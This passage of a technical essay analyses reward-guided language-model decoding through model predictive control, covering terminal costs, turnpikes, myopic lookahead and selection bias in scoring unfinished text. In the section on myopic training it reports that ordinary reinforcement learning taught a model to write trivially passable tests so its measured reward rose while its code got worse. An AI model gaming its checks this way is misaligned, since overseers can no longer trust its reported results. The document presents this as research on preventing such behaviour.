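where P is the product of (γ_i − 1) and Q the product of γ_i, both for i from 2 to N. A permanent mistake that costs 1 at every step has γ_i = i. Then P = (N − 1)! and Q = N!, so Q − P = (N − 1) · (N − 1)!, and α is exactly zero for every lookahead. Mistakes that fade give very different values:

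| Cost of the mistake at successive steps | α for N = 3 | α for N = 5 | α for N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0, … (repaired after two steps) | 0.667 | 0.933 | 0.998 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.81, … (fades by 10% per step) | 0.271 | 0.410 | 0.651 |
| 1, 1, 1, … (permanent) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No finite γ exists when the reward comes only at the end of the text. For example, a JSON response of exactly 200 tokens that opens with "Sure" is invalid, so it misses the reward, which we can count as a cost of 1 when the text ends. With a lookahead of 20 tokens and no terminal value, the best plan has zero cost until the decoder has written 180 tokens. The end then enters the window and V_20 jumps from 0 to 1, which violates the relaxed dynamic programming inequality for every positive α.

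Until the lookahead reaches the final reward, the optimal plan is to copy the base model, so the decoder opens with "Sure" exactly as often as the unsteered model does. A longer lookahead reveals this mistake sooner, but it can prevent the mistake only if it covers the whole response. An immediate penalty would have steered the decoder away from "Sure" before writing it, and the ability to revise earlier tokens would have let it correct the mistake afterward. Text generation with only a final reward has neither, so the results for MPC without a terminal cost do not apply.

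### Sampling in place of optimisation

The terminal-cost theorem assumes that the controller finds the best plan. A decoder can do this exactly for a one-token lookahead by scoring every token in the vocabulary. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10^45 plans. Planners such as the one Wang and colleagues describe instead draw K continuations and work with the best of those.

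Like any controller with an imperfect optimiser, a decoder can fall back on the unused part of its old plan, but it still has to find a suitable extension. Under the sequential improvement condition, a good next step exists, but the decoder may never sample it. If suitable extensions have a combined probability of 5% under the base model, ten independent samples miss all of them 60% of the time.

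### Receding and shrinking horizons

A receding horizon keeps its length, so its end moves forward with every step. This suits a refinery that runs indefinitely. A shrinking horizon has a fixed end and gets shorter as the process approaches it.

*On shrinking horizon move-blocking predictive control* (Farooqi, Fagiano and Colaneri, 2018) uses a shrinking horizon to control an electric train that must stop at the next station at a set time while using little energy. Each new plan covers only the rest of the journey. The unused part of the previous plan already covers this, so the proof of recursive feasibility needs no extra move and no rule for what happens after arrival. The proof also holds when the optimiser finds only locally optimal plans. Disturbances can break the guarantee, in which case the controller tries to miss its target by as little as possible. Decoding avoids this problem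 because nothing disturbs the prefix.

The same argument gives a guarantee for text. Suppose a decoder generates a complete draft, commits to its first tokens, samples new endings, and switches only if a new ending scores higher. The final response can't score below the first draft, even though each search only samples endings. This guarantee covers only the reward model's score. The decoder needs no terminal value, because the reward model scores each plan as a complete response.

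Replanning adds computation. For a 200-token response, generating one fresh ending per token means generating 20,100 tokens. Replanning every 20 tokens reduces this to 1,100. Farooqi and colleagues reduce the computation in their own problem by holding each control setting constant for many steps, but this has no useful counterpart in text because it would just repeat the same token.

Text also has no fixed end time. Generation ends when the decoder produces the end-of-sequence token, and a length limit sets only the latest stopping point. Most reward-guided decoders use a short receding window, so the real reward falls inside the window only for the last few tokens. Before that, these decoders depend entirely on the terminal value.

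### Economic MPC and the turnpike

Economic MPC is a branch of control theory that does without a given target. Faulwasser, Grüne and Müller (2017), in *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, describe its stage cost as expressing an economic objective rather than only penalising distance from a chosen equilibrium. For a plant, the stage cost might be negative profit. This looks closer to text, where the aim is a good result, not a particular state.

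The theory still has an equilibrium, but the optimisation determines it. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) gives an investment example. A company that invests x in one period receives 5x^0.34 in the next, reinvests part of it and consumes the rest. The aim is to maximise the sum of the logarithms of consumption. The best constant investment is about 2.23. Over a long but finite horizon, the optimal plan moves investment close to this level, keeps it there most of the time, and reduces it to zero at the end.

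The turnpike property means that, for any chosen distance from the equilibrium, there is a fixed limit on how many steps an optimal path spends farther away than that, however long the path is. It is named after the American toll road that a driver takes for the long middle part of a journey.

The usual way to prove it is through strict dissipativity. Let x_e be the equilibrium and ℓ_e the stage cost of staying there. The condition requires a storage function S, bounded below, with

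S(f(x, u)) ≤ S(x) + ℓ(x, u) − ℓ_e − ρ(x),

where ρ(x) is zero at the equilibrium and grows with distance from it. If S is stored energy and the excess cost ℓ − ℓ_e is energy supplied, the system loses some energy whenever it is away from x_e. Adding up the inequality over K steps shows that a path costs at least K · ℓ_e plus the sum of the losses ρ, minus a constant. If the system can reach the equilibrium at bounded cost, the optimal path costs at most K · ℓ_e plus another constant. The sum of the losses therefore has a fixed limit, and so does the number of steps far from x_e.

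Grüne bounds the performance of an economic MPC controller without terminal conditions. Over K steps, the bound has an error of K · δ(N), plus a term that vanishes as K grows. The per-step error δ(N) shrinks as the lookahead N grows, but it accumulates because the system settles near the equilibrium rather than at it. With suitable terminal conditions, the error from the short lookahead does not grow with K.

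Discrete actions do not by themselves rule out a turnpike. *Turnpike Properties in Discrete-Time Mixed-Integer Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Murray, 2020) proves a turnpike for problems with integer controls, assuming strict dissipativity and an equilibrium that the system can approach exponentially fast. It also proves that the integer controls exactly equal their equilibrium values close to the turnpike. Applied literally to text, this means a decoder on a turnpike would write the same token repeatedly.

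A more sensible version would define the equilibrium for a summary of the prefix, such as its topic and tone. The stage cost would still be a problem because it is zero whenever the decoder copies the base model, whatever the topic and tone. S would therefore have to fall at every unsteered step away from the equilibrium. Strict dissipativity could hold only if the base model's text drifted to that topic and tone without steering.

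Nobody appears to have proved a turnpike or strict dissipativity for token-by-token generation. The nearest results concern other parts of machine learning. In *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026) proved a turnpike across the layers of a residual network, a deep network in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Their networks can produce an answer at intermediate layers, and the training loss includes a term for each of those answers. The total loss has a limit that does not depend on depth, and every poor answer adds at least a fixed amount to the total, so only a limited number of answers can be poor. *Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance* (2026) proves a related property for the outputs of recurrent networks in training. In both results the controls are the trained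 weights, and the losses accumulate along the way. Tasks such as translation, where a reward model can score every sentence, seem a more promising place to look for a turnpike in text than a response with a single final score.

### Three useful meanings of "stable"

Asymptotic stability has little to offer here, but "stable" can still describe three properties of a decoder that someone could prove or refute.

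The most useful is that the promised value does not fall during generation. Suppose that the terminal value W equals the actual reward on finished text, and that the decoder always finds a next step that satisfies the sequential improvement condition. Adding up the inequalities from the prompt to the end gives

final reward − total stage cost ≥ W(prompt).

If the decoder samples its tokens, the same statement holds for the averages. The statement doesn't require an equilibrium, a measure of distance or a growth bound. Like a Lyapunov function, W moves in only one direction, but the text doesn't converge to a point.

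"Stable" can also mean that an acceptable completion stays reachable, which is recursive feasibility for text. Call a prefix safe if at least one of its completions scores above a chosen threshold. Every safe, unfinished prefix then has a safe next token, the next token of that completion. Safe prefixes therefore form the kind of set that control engineers struggle to find, but it is hard to tell whether a given prefix is safe. "Acceptable" again refers to the score, so a harmful text can qualify as safe if the reward model is flawed.

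The third meaning is that divergence from the base model stays bounded. *TreeBoN* (2024) restates the whole regularised objective at the token level, but a per-token limit is weak, because 0.05 per token allows a total of 10 over 200 tokens. The objective also limits divergence over the whole response. If a decoder scores at least as high as the base model on expected reward minus β times the divergence, and rewards span a range R, its total divergence is at most R/β.

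A decoder that only approximates q\* can keep its average divergence within this limit and still make a rare response common. A divergence of 1, measured with natural logarithms, is enough to raise the probability of some kind of response from one in a million to about 9.5%. By contrast, with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, the exact distribution q\* multiplies the probability of any response by at most 2.72.

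A sceptic could object that, without an equilibrium or an informative stage cost, the control vocabulary is only an analogy that applies engineering terms to ordinary search. Parts of the literature are open to this objection. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes training from human feedback as a control loop in which the model is the system, the feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. That description is reasonable, but no guarantee follows from it.

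However, a proof does carry over to reward-guided decoding. The shift-and-append argument compares two plans using an exact model and an inequality for the terminal value, and both can exist for text. The positive stage cost is needed only to show that the falling cost implies convergence to a target. The bound on the total cost of a finite response holds without it. The argument is dynamic programming, which does not require a physical machine. An experimenter could also detect failures of the transferred claims, since W might drop after a token or a prefix might lose its last acceptable completion. The sceptic is right that "equilibrium" and "asymptotic stability" make no such testable claims about an ordinary response.

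## Myopia: when a short lookahead chooses the wrong token

A decoder with an exact model of its dynamics can still write a poor response, because it compares plans over N tokens while the reward depends on the whole text. A token choice is myopic if it starts the best plan over the next N tokens but not the best complete text. Both comparisons use the decoder's own score, which may differ from what people want.

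### A three-word answer

Suppose a user asks, "Is the museum open on Monday? Answer in three words." The museum is closed on Mondays. Each word counts as one token, and the decoder must open with "Happy" or "Closed". It uses the greedy ARGS rule with β = 0.1, so the net value of a plan is the reward model's score of the extended prefix minus a stage cost of −0.1 times the plan's log-probability under the base model. With invented numbers, the best plans in the two branches are:

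| Lookahead N | Plan | Base probability | Reward-model score | Stage cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Happy | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | Closed | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Happy to | 0.27 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| 2 | Closed on | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 3 | Happy to help | 0.216 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Closed on Mondays | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With N = 1 the decoder writes "Happy" because the friendly opening scores well by itself. That opening leaves no room for the answer, so with N = 3 the decoder writes "Closed" instead.

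Looking two tokens ahead doesn't help here, and in other cases it can make the choice worse. If "Closed" alone scored 0.8, its net value would be 0.64, and the one-token decoder would choose correctly while the two-token decoder would still choose "Happy". Both rely on W, the score of unfinished text, and only the three-token decoder uses the actual reward. A lookahead of one would be enough if W gave each opening the value of the best answer it can lead to, net of the stage costs of later tokens.

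Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, give a condition under which choosing one token at a time is nearly optimal. When the same token is appended to two texts of equal length, the gap between their scores must not grow. If the greedy token and the best token differ in score by at most ε, appending the rest of the best text to both keeps the gap within ε. Choosing the greedy token therefore lowers the best achievable score by at most ε. The museum example violates the condition because "Happy" and "Closed" differ by 0.3, so "Happy on Mondays" would have to score at least 0.6. For rewards that satisfy only a weaker version of the condition, Shin and colleagues replace the greedy choice with a lookahead of several tokens.

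Without any such condition, a planner guided only by step-by-step scores can end with nothing when an arbitrarily large reward was available, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. Beam search, which keeps the B best partial plans instead of one, can fail in the same way, because the right opening can drop out of the beam at the first step. One step of lookahead solves some of these problems but would fail on those whose rewards arrive later. In the paper's experiments, a language model answered questions by moving through a graph of facts. Greedy choice, beam search and lookahead all performed equally well when the experimenters forced a correct first move, and all three failed when the forced move was tempting but wrong.

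### Likely tokens and short-sighted training

Researchers also use "myopic" for language models working without any reward. Lowering the temperature is a common way to make a model's output more predictable. It raises each next-token probability to a power α > 1 and rescales at every step. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) instead uses the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete text to the power α and rescales once.

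Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.6, followed by ten equally likely endings, and token B a probability of 0.4, followed by one certain ending. The most probable complete text starts with B and has probability 0.4, while each text that starts with A has probability 0.06. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling picks A 69% of the time, but the power distribution picks it 18% of the time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, uses a similar construction to prove that the two methods can favour opposite tokens. The difference is smaller in an example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), where a token with uncertain continuations has a probability of 30.8% under low temperature and 21.3% under the power distribution.

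A training objective can also be myopic. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, whereas a myopic objective credits it only with its immediate reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a myopic objective to stop a model from learning plans whose early steps corrupt later rewards. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were trivial to pass, so its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better, held-out tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

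A model trained this way can still behave coherently over long spans, just as training on next-token prediction produces coherent paragraphs. MONA can also add a reward for how useful an overseer expects each action to be later, which serves as a terminal value in a controller with N = 1. MONA's short horizon is a safeguard, and a longer lookahead carries a risk for a reward-guided decoder too, despite its benefits, because a more thorough search can find more ways to exploit a flawed reward model.

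### No terminal value, no guidance

Suppose the reward model in the museum example scores only finished answers and the decoder has no terminal value. With one or two tokens of lookahead, no plan receives any reward, so the plans differ only in stage cost. The greedy decoder picks the plan with the highest probability under the base model, and that plan starts with "Happy".

As in the JSON example, a decoder that chooses distributions over tokens copies the base model until the final reward falls within its lookahead. Before then, reversing the sign of every reward would not change its choices. At the start of a 200-token response, a lookahead of 199 tokens therefore gives it no more information about the reward than a lookahead of one. Better optimisation can't help, because the decoder already solves its planning problem exactly.

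A decoder that cannot look ahead to the end of the sequence and has no terminal value needs a score it can compute before the sequence is complete, such as the base model's own likelihood.

### Predictive-Decoding: lookahead by likelihood

Ma and colleagues use likelihood in Predictive-Decoding, which applies model predictive control to steps of reasoning. A step is a line of a program or an action in a simulated household, not a token. In their formulation, the ideal controller takes the step whose best continuation to the end of the task has the highest total reward, while an ordinary language model takes the most probable step given the past. In one of their examples, an agent looking for a bowl picks up a phone and later can't take the bowl because it can carry only one object.

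To approximate the ideal controller, their decoder samples K continuations, each covering the current step and up to T₀ further steps. It draws one with probability proportional to exp(P_k/τ), where P_k is the probability of continuation k under the language model and τ controls how strongly the draw favours probable continuations. It then commits only to the first step of that continuation. The decoder has no terminal value, so its choice ignores anything beyond the window.

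To measure how myopic a model is, Ma and colleagues define the myopic gap: the probability of the most probable complete solution minus the probability of the solution the model reaches by taking the most probable step each time. They class a case as myopic if the gap exceeds 0.01. Since nobody can search all solutions, they use beam search and Predictive-Decoding to find highly probable ones, and the true gap may be larger. For Llama-3 8B, a small open model, they report:

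| Benchmark | Cases | Myopic overall | Myopic among wrong answers | Myopic among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,319 | 62.8% | 76.5% | 57.3% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 4,990 | 59.1% | 61.8% | 52.7% |

In the same counts, the model answered 65% of the myopic GSM8K cases correctly, against 82% of the others. On MATH the figures were 27% and 34%. Myopia may not be the cause of the lower accuracy, because a hard problem can both spread the model's probability over many solutions and lead it to a wrong answer. Solution length also affects whether a case exceeds the threshold. If no complete solution has a probability above 0.01, the gap can't exceed 0.01, however myopic the model is.

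More fundamentally, the gap measures likelihood, not reward. A positive gap means that the model missed a more probable text, which may not be better. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested whether answers improve when a model follows whole-text likelihood more closely. They trained models to match the power distribution much more closely than existing samplers do. Accuracy rose above that of low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suited the task, so looking ahead for more probable text is an unreliable way to find better text. They also recreated most of the gains of an existing sampler with a simple procedure that writes several responses in parallel and periodically keeps the most probable ones.

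Ma and colleagues also tested whether foresight makes the scores of intermediate steps more accurate. They compared a model's scores with human labels, with and without three steps of foresight:

| Task and scoring model | Calibration error | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld), GPT-3.5 | 0.165 → 0.108 | 0.133 → 0.291 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3 8B | 0.332 → 0.323 | 0.417 → 0.376 |

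Calibration error and correlation both improved on the household tasks, but on GSM8K the calibration error barely changed and the correlation got worse. The average score of the first wrong step in a GSM8K solution was in the normal range for correct steps. The scores of the faulty solutions did not drop clearly below that range until a few steps later, so a planner with a very short window would miss such a mistake.

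In the household tasks, the model also had to predict how the environment would respond. With the environment's real responses instead, the correlation rose to 0.521. This source of error doesn't affect plain text.

The length of the lookahead mattered much more for programming than for arithmetic. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Further steps T₀ | Computation relative to plain decoding | GSM8K accuracy | HumanEval accuracy |
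|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 1 | 71.3% | 44.3% |
| 1 | 3.6 | 77.0% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 7.2 | 76.4% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 14.4 | 77.9% | 52.4% |
| 6 | 21.5 | 78.5% | 57.3% |

On GSM8K, 5.7 of the 7.2 points gained come with one further step, so much of the gain may come from sampling several candidates and favouring the likely ones. On HumanEval, 12.2 of the 13 points come only as the lookahead grows from one step to six, which also increases computation about sixfold.

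Other runs partly separate the two effects. Sampling two continuations with six further steps takes less computation than sampling eight with two steps, and it solved 51.2% of the HumanEval problems against 48.8%, a difference of about four problems. With six continuations, accuracy was 50.6%, lower than with either four or eight, so differences of this size could be noise. When computation is similar, the results only slightly favour a longer lookahead.

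Predictive-Decoding can also use a reward. On GSM8K, using a reward model to pick the best of several complete solutions raised accuracy from 70.4% to 85.9%. Predictive-Decoding with the same reward model reached 87.9% with about four times the computation, and 89.9% with about eight times. Most of the improvement therefore came from judging complete solutions. In the household tasks, where GPT-3.5 used a hand-written reward, increasing the foresight from zero to six steps while keeping the reward the same raised the success rate from 7.5% to 13.4%, but it also used more computation.

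### Sequential Monte Carlo: lookahead by reward

In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study lookahead in a sequential Monte Carlo sampler that uses rewards throughout generation. The sampler develops a set of partial responses, called particles, in parallel. It extends each particle by a block of tokens and multiplies the particle's weight by a factor that depends on the reward. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the sampler copies heavy particles and drops light ones.

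With a prefix-only target, a particle's weight depends only on the rewards it has already received. If the reward comes only at the end and the sampler draws from the same next-token distribution that the target uses, every weight factor before the end is 1. All particles keep equal weights until then, so the sampler generates complete responses before choosing among them.

A lookahead target multiplies the weight by a factor L, which sums the rewards and probabilities of all possible continuations. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues prove that the resulting weight is the best prediction, in mean squared error, of the weight the finished response will have. Leaving L out adds an error that grows as L moves away from 1, while estimating L from J sampled continuations adds an error proportional to 1/J.

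Their experiments used 16 particles and J = 2. On HumanEval they compared the full method with a prefix-only sampler that had the same reward:

| Model | Prefix-only | Full method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.7% | 87.8% | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.0% | 85.4% | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 62.8% | 78.1% | 15.3 |

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the corresponding gains were 8.0, 2.6 and 8.8 points.

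Markovic-Voronov and colleagues attribute these gains to lookahead, but the full method also has a rejuvenation step that the prefix-only sampler lacks. After copying particles, it proposes a new final block for each low-scoring duplicate, up to twice. Lookahead affects only the probability of accepting the new block, and the ordinary particle weights are prefix-only in both samplers. Rejuvenation therefore gives weak candidates new proposals as well as judging them by their likely future. The experiment has no version that rejuvenates without lookahead, so the gains can be attributed only to the combination.

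Extra computation alone does not seem to explain the full method's advantage. On 82 HumanEval problems, the prefix-only sampler stayed at about 73% even with more than 16 particles, while the full method reached 94% at roughly 144,000 tokens per problem. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of lookahead from that of rejuvenation.

The reward in the programming experiments came mainly from running unit tests, which is also how HumanEval grades programs, so the sampler's score was unusually close to what the benchmark measures. A reward model trained on human preferences measures quality much less directly, so the same amount of lookahead might bring a smaller real improvement.

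### Textual MPC: planning or rewriting?

Textual MPC, which Wang and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, comes from a paper that defines planning over a moving window usually shorter than the text. The algorithm they tested writes complete responses instead:

1. The language model writes a first response, and the algorithm splits it into segments, such as groups of three sentences.
2. Segments that score above a threshold enter a store called the subgoal buffer.
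3. The model writes several new complete responses, with material from the buffer in its prompt. Good segments from these enter the buffer and can replace weaker ones.
4. After a few rounds, the algorithm returns the complete response with the highest reward.

For programming, a subgoal is a program that passes some of the tests, and the model rewrites the whole program each time.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.1 8B on translating Chinese literature, writing long assistant replies and writing short Python programs. The translation scores below come from an automatic quality measure separate from the reward model. RE-Control uses a learned value function to steer the model's internal states, and TPO uses written critiques to repeatedly rewrite complete responses.

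| Method | To English | To Russian | To German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| ARGS | 64.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 |
| RE-Control | 86.4 | 85.0 | 87.2 |
| TPO | 88.8 | 92.6 | 87.7 |
| Best of 60 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| Sentence-by-sentence rewriting | 92.7 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| Textual MPC | 94.6 | 91.5 | 91.7 |

ARGS, which looks ahead one token, did far worse than the unsteered model. Myopia could explain this, but so could unreliable scores for unfinished text. Best-of-60 sampling compares finished translations, so it is not myopic, yet it also scored below the unsteered model in Russian and German. A high reward evidently did not ensure a good score on the separate measure.

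On long replies, GPT-4 as a judge preferred Textual MPC to a model fine-tuned on the same preferences and to best-of-20 sampling, which generates 20 responses per prompt to Textual MPC's ten. In the programming task, Textual MPC solved 61% of 500 problems, against 48% for TPO. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, and the final grade was whether it passed all of them, so the method could check its drafts against the grading criterion before submitting one, which real users can't always do.

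None of the experiments varies the length of the planning window, so no part of the gain can be credited to a particular horizon. The translation results give a rough idea of how much rewriting contributes. In the sentence-by-sentence baseline, the same language model translates a whole paragraph and then rewrites each sentence separately. This baseline achieves 81% of Textual MPC's gain over the unsteered model in English, 78% in Russian and 74% in German. The rest of the gain covers everything else Textual MPC adds, including flexible segments, the buffer and repeated selection by reward.

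Repetition alone doesn't explain that remainder. When Wang and colleagues reduced the buffer and the segmentation to a single item each, further rounds of English translation brought no improvement. With the full buffer, the average reward on long replies rose from 4.36 after one round to 4.53 after two and 4.60 after three. The evidence therefore suggests that the gain comes mainly from rewriting and from reusing good segments, and that a short planning horizon adds nothing measurable.

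Wang and colleagues prove no stability or optimality result for Textual MPC, and the terminal-cost proof from model predictive control doesn't apply to their algorithm. That proof assumes a controller that carries out part of a plan and continues from the state it reaches. Textual MPC returns to the prompt in every round, and it has no terminal value that could satisfy the sequential improvement condition.

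Like a decoder that redrafts complete endings, it does have the simpler guarantee that the result can't score below the first draft. But translation quality, measured separately, declined slightly after the third round.

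## Exploiting the score of unfinished text

Best-of-n sampling and Textual MPC score complete drafts. But a decoder with a short lookahead scores unfinished text and must rely on the terminal value W alone, which can be a wrong estimate of how good the finished text will be. The more candidates the decoder compares, the more likely it is to pick one whose W is too high.

Short-horizon exploitation means raising the score at the end of the lookahead without raising the reward of the finished text. The museum decoder did this when it chose "Happy", which scored 0.7, and ended up with "Happy to help", which scored 0.2. This choice was also myopic, since a three-token lookahead would have avoided it. The JSON decoder's mistake was only myopic, because it had no terminal value that could be wrong and its lookahead ended before the reward.

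A reward model can also overrate complete responses that people dislike. Scoring only finished text removes short-horizon exploitation but leaves this error in place.

### What training leaves open

The usual training loss compares complete responses, so it doesn't include scores for unfinished ones. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model that minimises this loss can therefore give an unfinished response any score. Their proof writes the score of a text as a sum of one reward per token. Training determines the sum for each complete response but not how it is divided among the tokens. For example, if a two-token response should score 1, the tokens can contribute 0 and 1, or 5 and −4, with the same loss. The first token alone scores 0 in the first case and 5 in the second.

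In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern about methods that train a model to spread one response's score over its tokens. They argue, but do not measure, that neutral words such as "and" can receive high rewards just so that the total matches the response's score.

The theorem doesn't say that real reward models score prefixes at random. A neural network processes finished and unfinished text with the same weights, so some of what it learns about one may carry over to the other. To see how much, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and cut a quarter of the pairs at each of three lengths. Two people picked the summary in each pair that looked more promising to complete, and the researchers compared these choices with the reward model's ranking, leaving out ties:

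| Share of the summary shown | Agreement between people and reward model |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% |

Random guessing would agree half the time. Each row has only about ten pairs, so these figures are rough, but they provide no evidence that the reward model could rank unfinished summaries.

An arbitrary score can be useless without being misleading. In an example from the same paper, the last token carries the whole reward and every earlier token gets zero. All unfinished texts then score the same, so until the final token a one-token decoder behaves as if it had no terminal value. In the museum example, a sampling decoder that must open with "Happy" or "Closed" picks "Happy" 60% of the time, as the base model does. The exact distribution q\*, with β = 0.1, would make "Closed on Mondays" about 250 times as likely as "Happy to help". The reward first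 affects the decoder's choice at the third token, and a decoder that opened with "Happy" can then only choose how to finish "Happy to".

The same freedom also allows a score that promises more than any completion delivers. Take a reward model that scores every text sensibly, and add 2 points to each unfinished text that starts with "Certainly". The training loss stays the same because no complete response has changed its score. Now run the ARGS sampling rule with w = 1.5:

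1. Suppose the base model opens with "Certainly" 2% of the time and the openings would otherwise score the same. The bonus multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, and the decoder opens with "Certainly" 29% of the time.
2. In the middle of the response, every candidate carries the bonus, so it has no effect on the choice.
3. At the end of a good answer, the base model might stop with a probability of 50%. Stopping would forfeit the bonus, so the decoder stops only 4.7% of the time and otherwise keeps writing. A greedy decoder continues as long as some next token has a base probability above 2.5%.

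When the response finally ends, its score drops by 2 points. The sequential improvement condition rules out this kind of fall in W. If unfinished text instead scores too low, the decoder gains by stopping early.

### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

A scorer with no consistent preference for any feature still misleads a decoder that picks the highest score. Suppose that the true values of the candidates follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation τ, and that the scorer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. (These symbols no longer stand for the sampling temperature and the logistic function.) If a candidate scores d above average, the expected true lead is

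d · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The fraction is the covariance between score and true value, τ², divided by the variance of the scores, τ² + σ². With τ = σ, half of any apparent lead is real on average. The formula also applies to the candidate with the highest score, because the other candidates' scores add no information about its true value once its own score is known.

If all candidates are equally good, τ is zero and the whole lead is noise. The highest of n independent draws from a standard Gaussian averages 0.56 for n = 2, 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.51 for n = 100. The highest-scoring of 16 equally good candidates therefore scores, on average, about 1.77σ above its true value.

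Choices between single tokens are the most exposed because their true values usually differ so little. Let the true value of a prefix be its mean value, the expected final reward if the base model finishes the text. Each token that the base model writes moves this value up or down, and the expected variances of these moves add up exactly to the variance of the final reward. If final rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and responses have 200 tokens, the average token accounts for a variance of 1/200, which makes τ about 0.07. With σ = 0.5 for every score, the calculation gives:

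| What the decoder compares | True spread τ | Apparent lead of the best of 16 | Real lead | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Blocks of 20 tokens | 0.32 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 29% |
| Complete responses | 1.00 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 80% |

These are averages, and a few tokens affect the reward far more than the rest. For example, "Sure" at the start of a JSON response determines the whole reward.

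If the noise were independent at every step, choosing token by token would still work better. Two hundred real gains of 0.0175 add up to 3.5, compared with 1.58 from choosing once among complete responses. But a learned scorer tends to repeat its errors. If it overrates a friendly tone at one token, it probably does so at the next, and the errors add up instead of cancelling. Repeated selection also takes the text far from the base model. Each best-of-16 pick adds at most 1.84 to the KL divergence, so two hundred picks can add up to 367, while choosing among complete responses takes only one pick. The reward model was probably trained on little text that unusual.

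Near-ties between tokens cause a further problem for greedy decoders. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) proves that a scoring error larger than half the gap between the two best candidates can reverse which one is chosen. The paper proposes comparing candidates in pairs, giving less weight to uncertain scores, and then sampling from the resulting ratings, so that an error can shift the choice probabilities only in proportion to its size. But sampling gives this stability even without pairwise comparisons. In the ARGS sampling rule with temperature 1, reward errors of at most ε can change the probability of any set of tokens by at most w · ε. The theorem therefore favours sampling over taking the maximum, but it does not show that pairwise comparison adds robustness.

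Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use selection bias to ask how many candidates a search should compare. Their model has one correct candidate among n, and its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The best of the n − 1 wrong candidates gains roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from noise, an approximation that is too high for small n. Setting this equal to Δ gives a limit of

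n̂ = 1 + exp( Δ² / 2σ² ).

The limit is about 8 candidates when Δ = 2σ and 91 when Δ = 3σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues expect search beyond this limit to do worse than taking a single sample, but their model doesn't imply that. In the model, all candidates have the same noise and the correct one has higher quality, so the top scorer is always more likely to be correct than a random pick from the same pool. Beyond n̂ the top score is a poor guide, but selecting by it does harm only if the errors favour bad candidates.

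Their experiment suggests this can happen. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 reasoning questions using beam search, which compared up to 16 candidate reasoning steps at a time. When the search scored steps by the language model's own confidence in the text, accuracy stayed flat for Qwen but fell by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. The same search raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral when it used a process reward model, a scorer trained to judge single steps. The experiment tested no more than 16 candidates, so it doesn't show at what number the process reward model would stop helping.

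### Failures in practice

Raising the reward weight is the simplest way to put more pressure on the score of unfinished text. On a summarisation task, Rashid and colleagues found the same kind of drop in average reward as with ARGS, even though they had also trained their steering model on partial text. These are their average rewards:

| Candidates per token | w = 1.5 | w = 2.0 | w = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
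| 5 | 3.65 | 3.72 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 2.65 |
| 15 | 2.07 | 2.21 | 2.88 |

The summaries were evaluated with a different reward model, one that scores complete text. With five or ten candidates, putting extra weight on the steering score lowered the evaluation reward, but with 15 candidates that reward was still rising. Strongly steered text may become incoherent because the base model's probabilities count for little, but a fluent summary that misses the point can also get a low reward, and the averages don't distinguish the two.

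In English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4. Each score has a reported uncertainty of more than three points, so the drop is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the much larger losses that Wang and colleagues measured for ARGS on Chinese literature.

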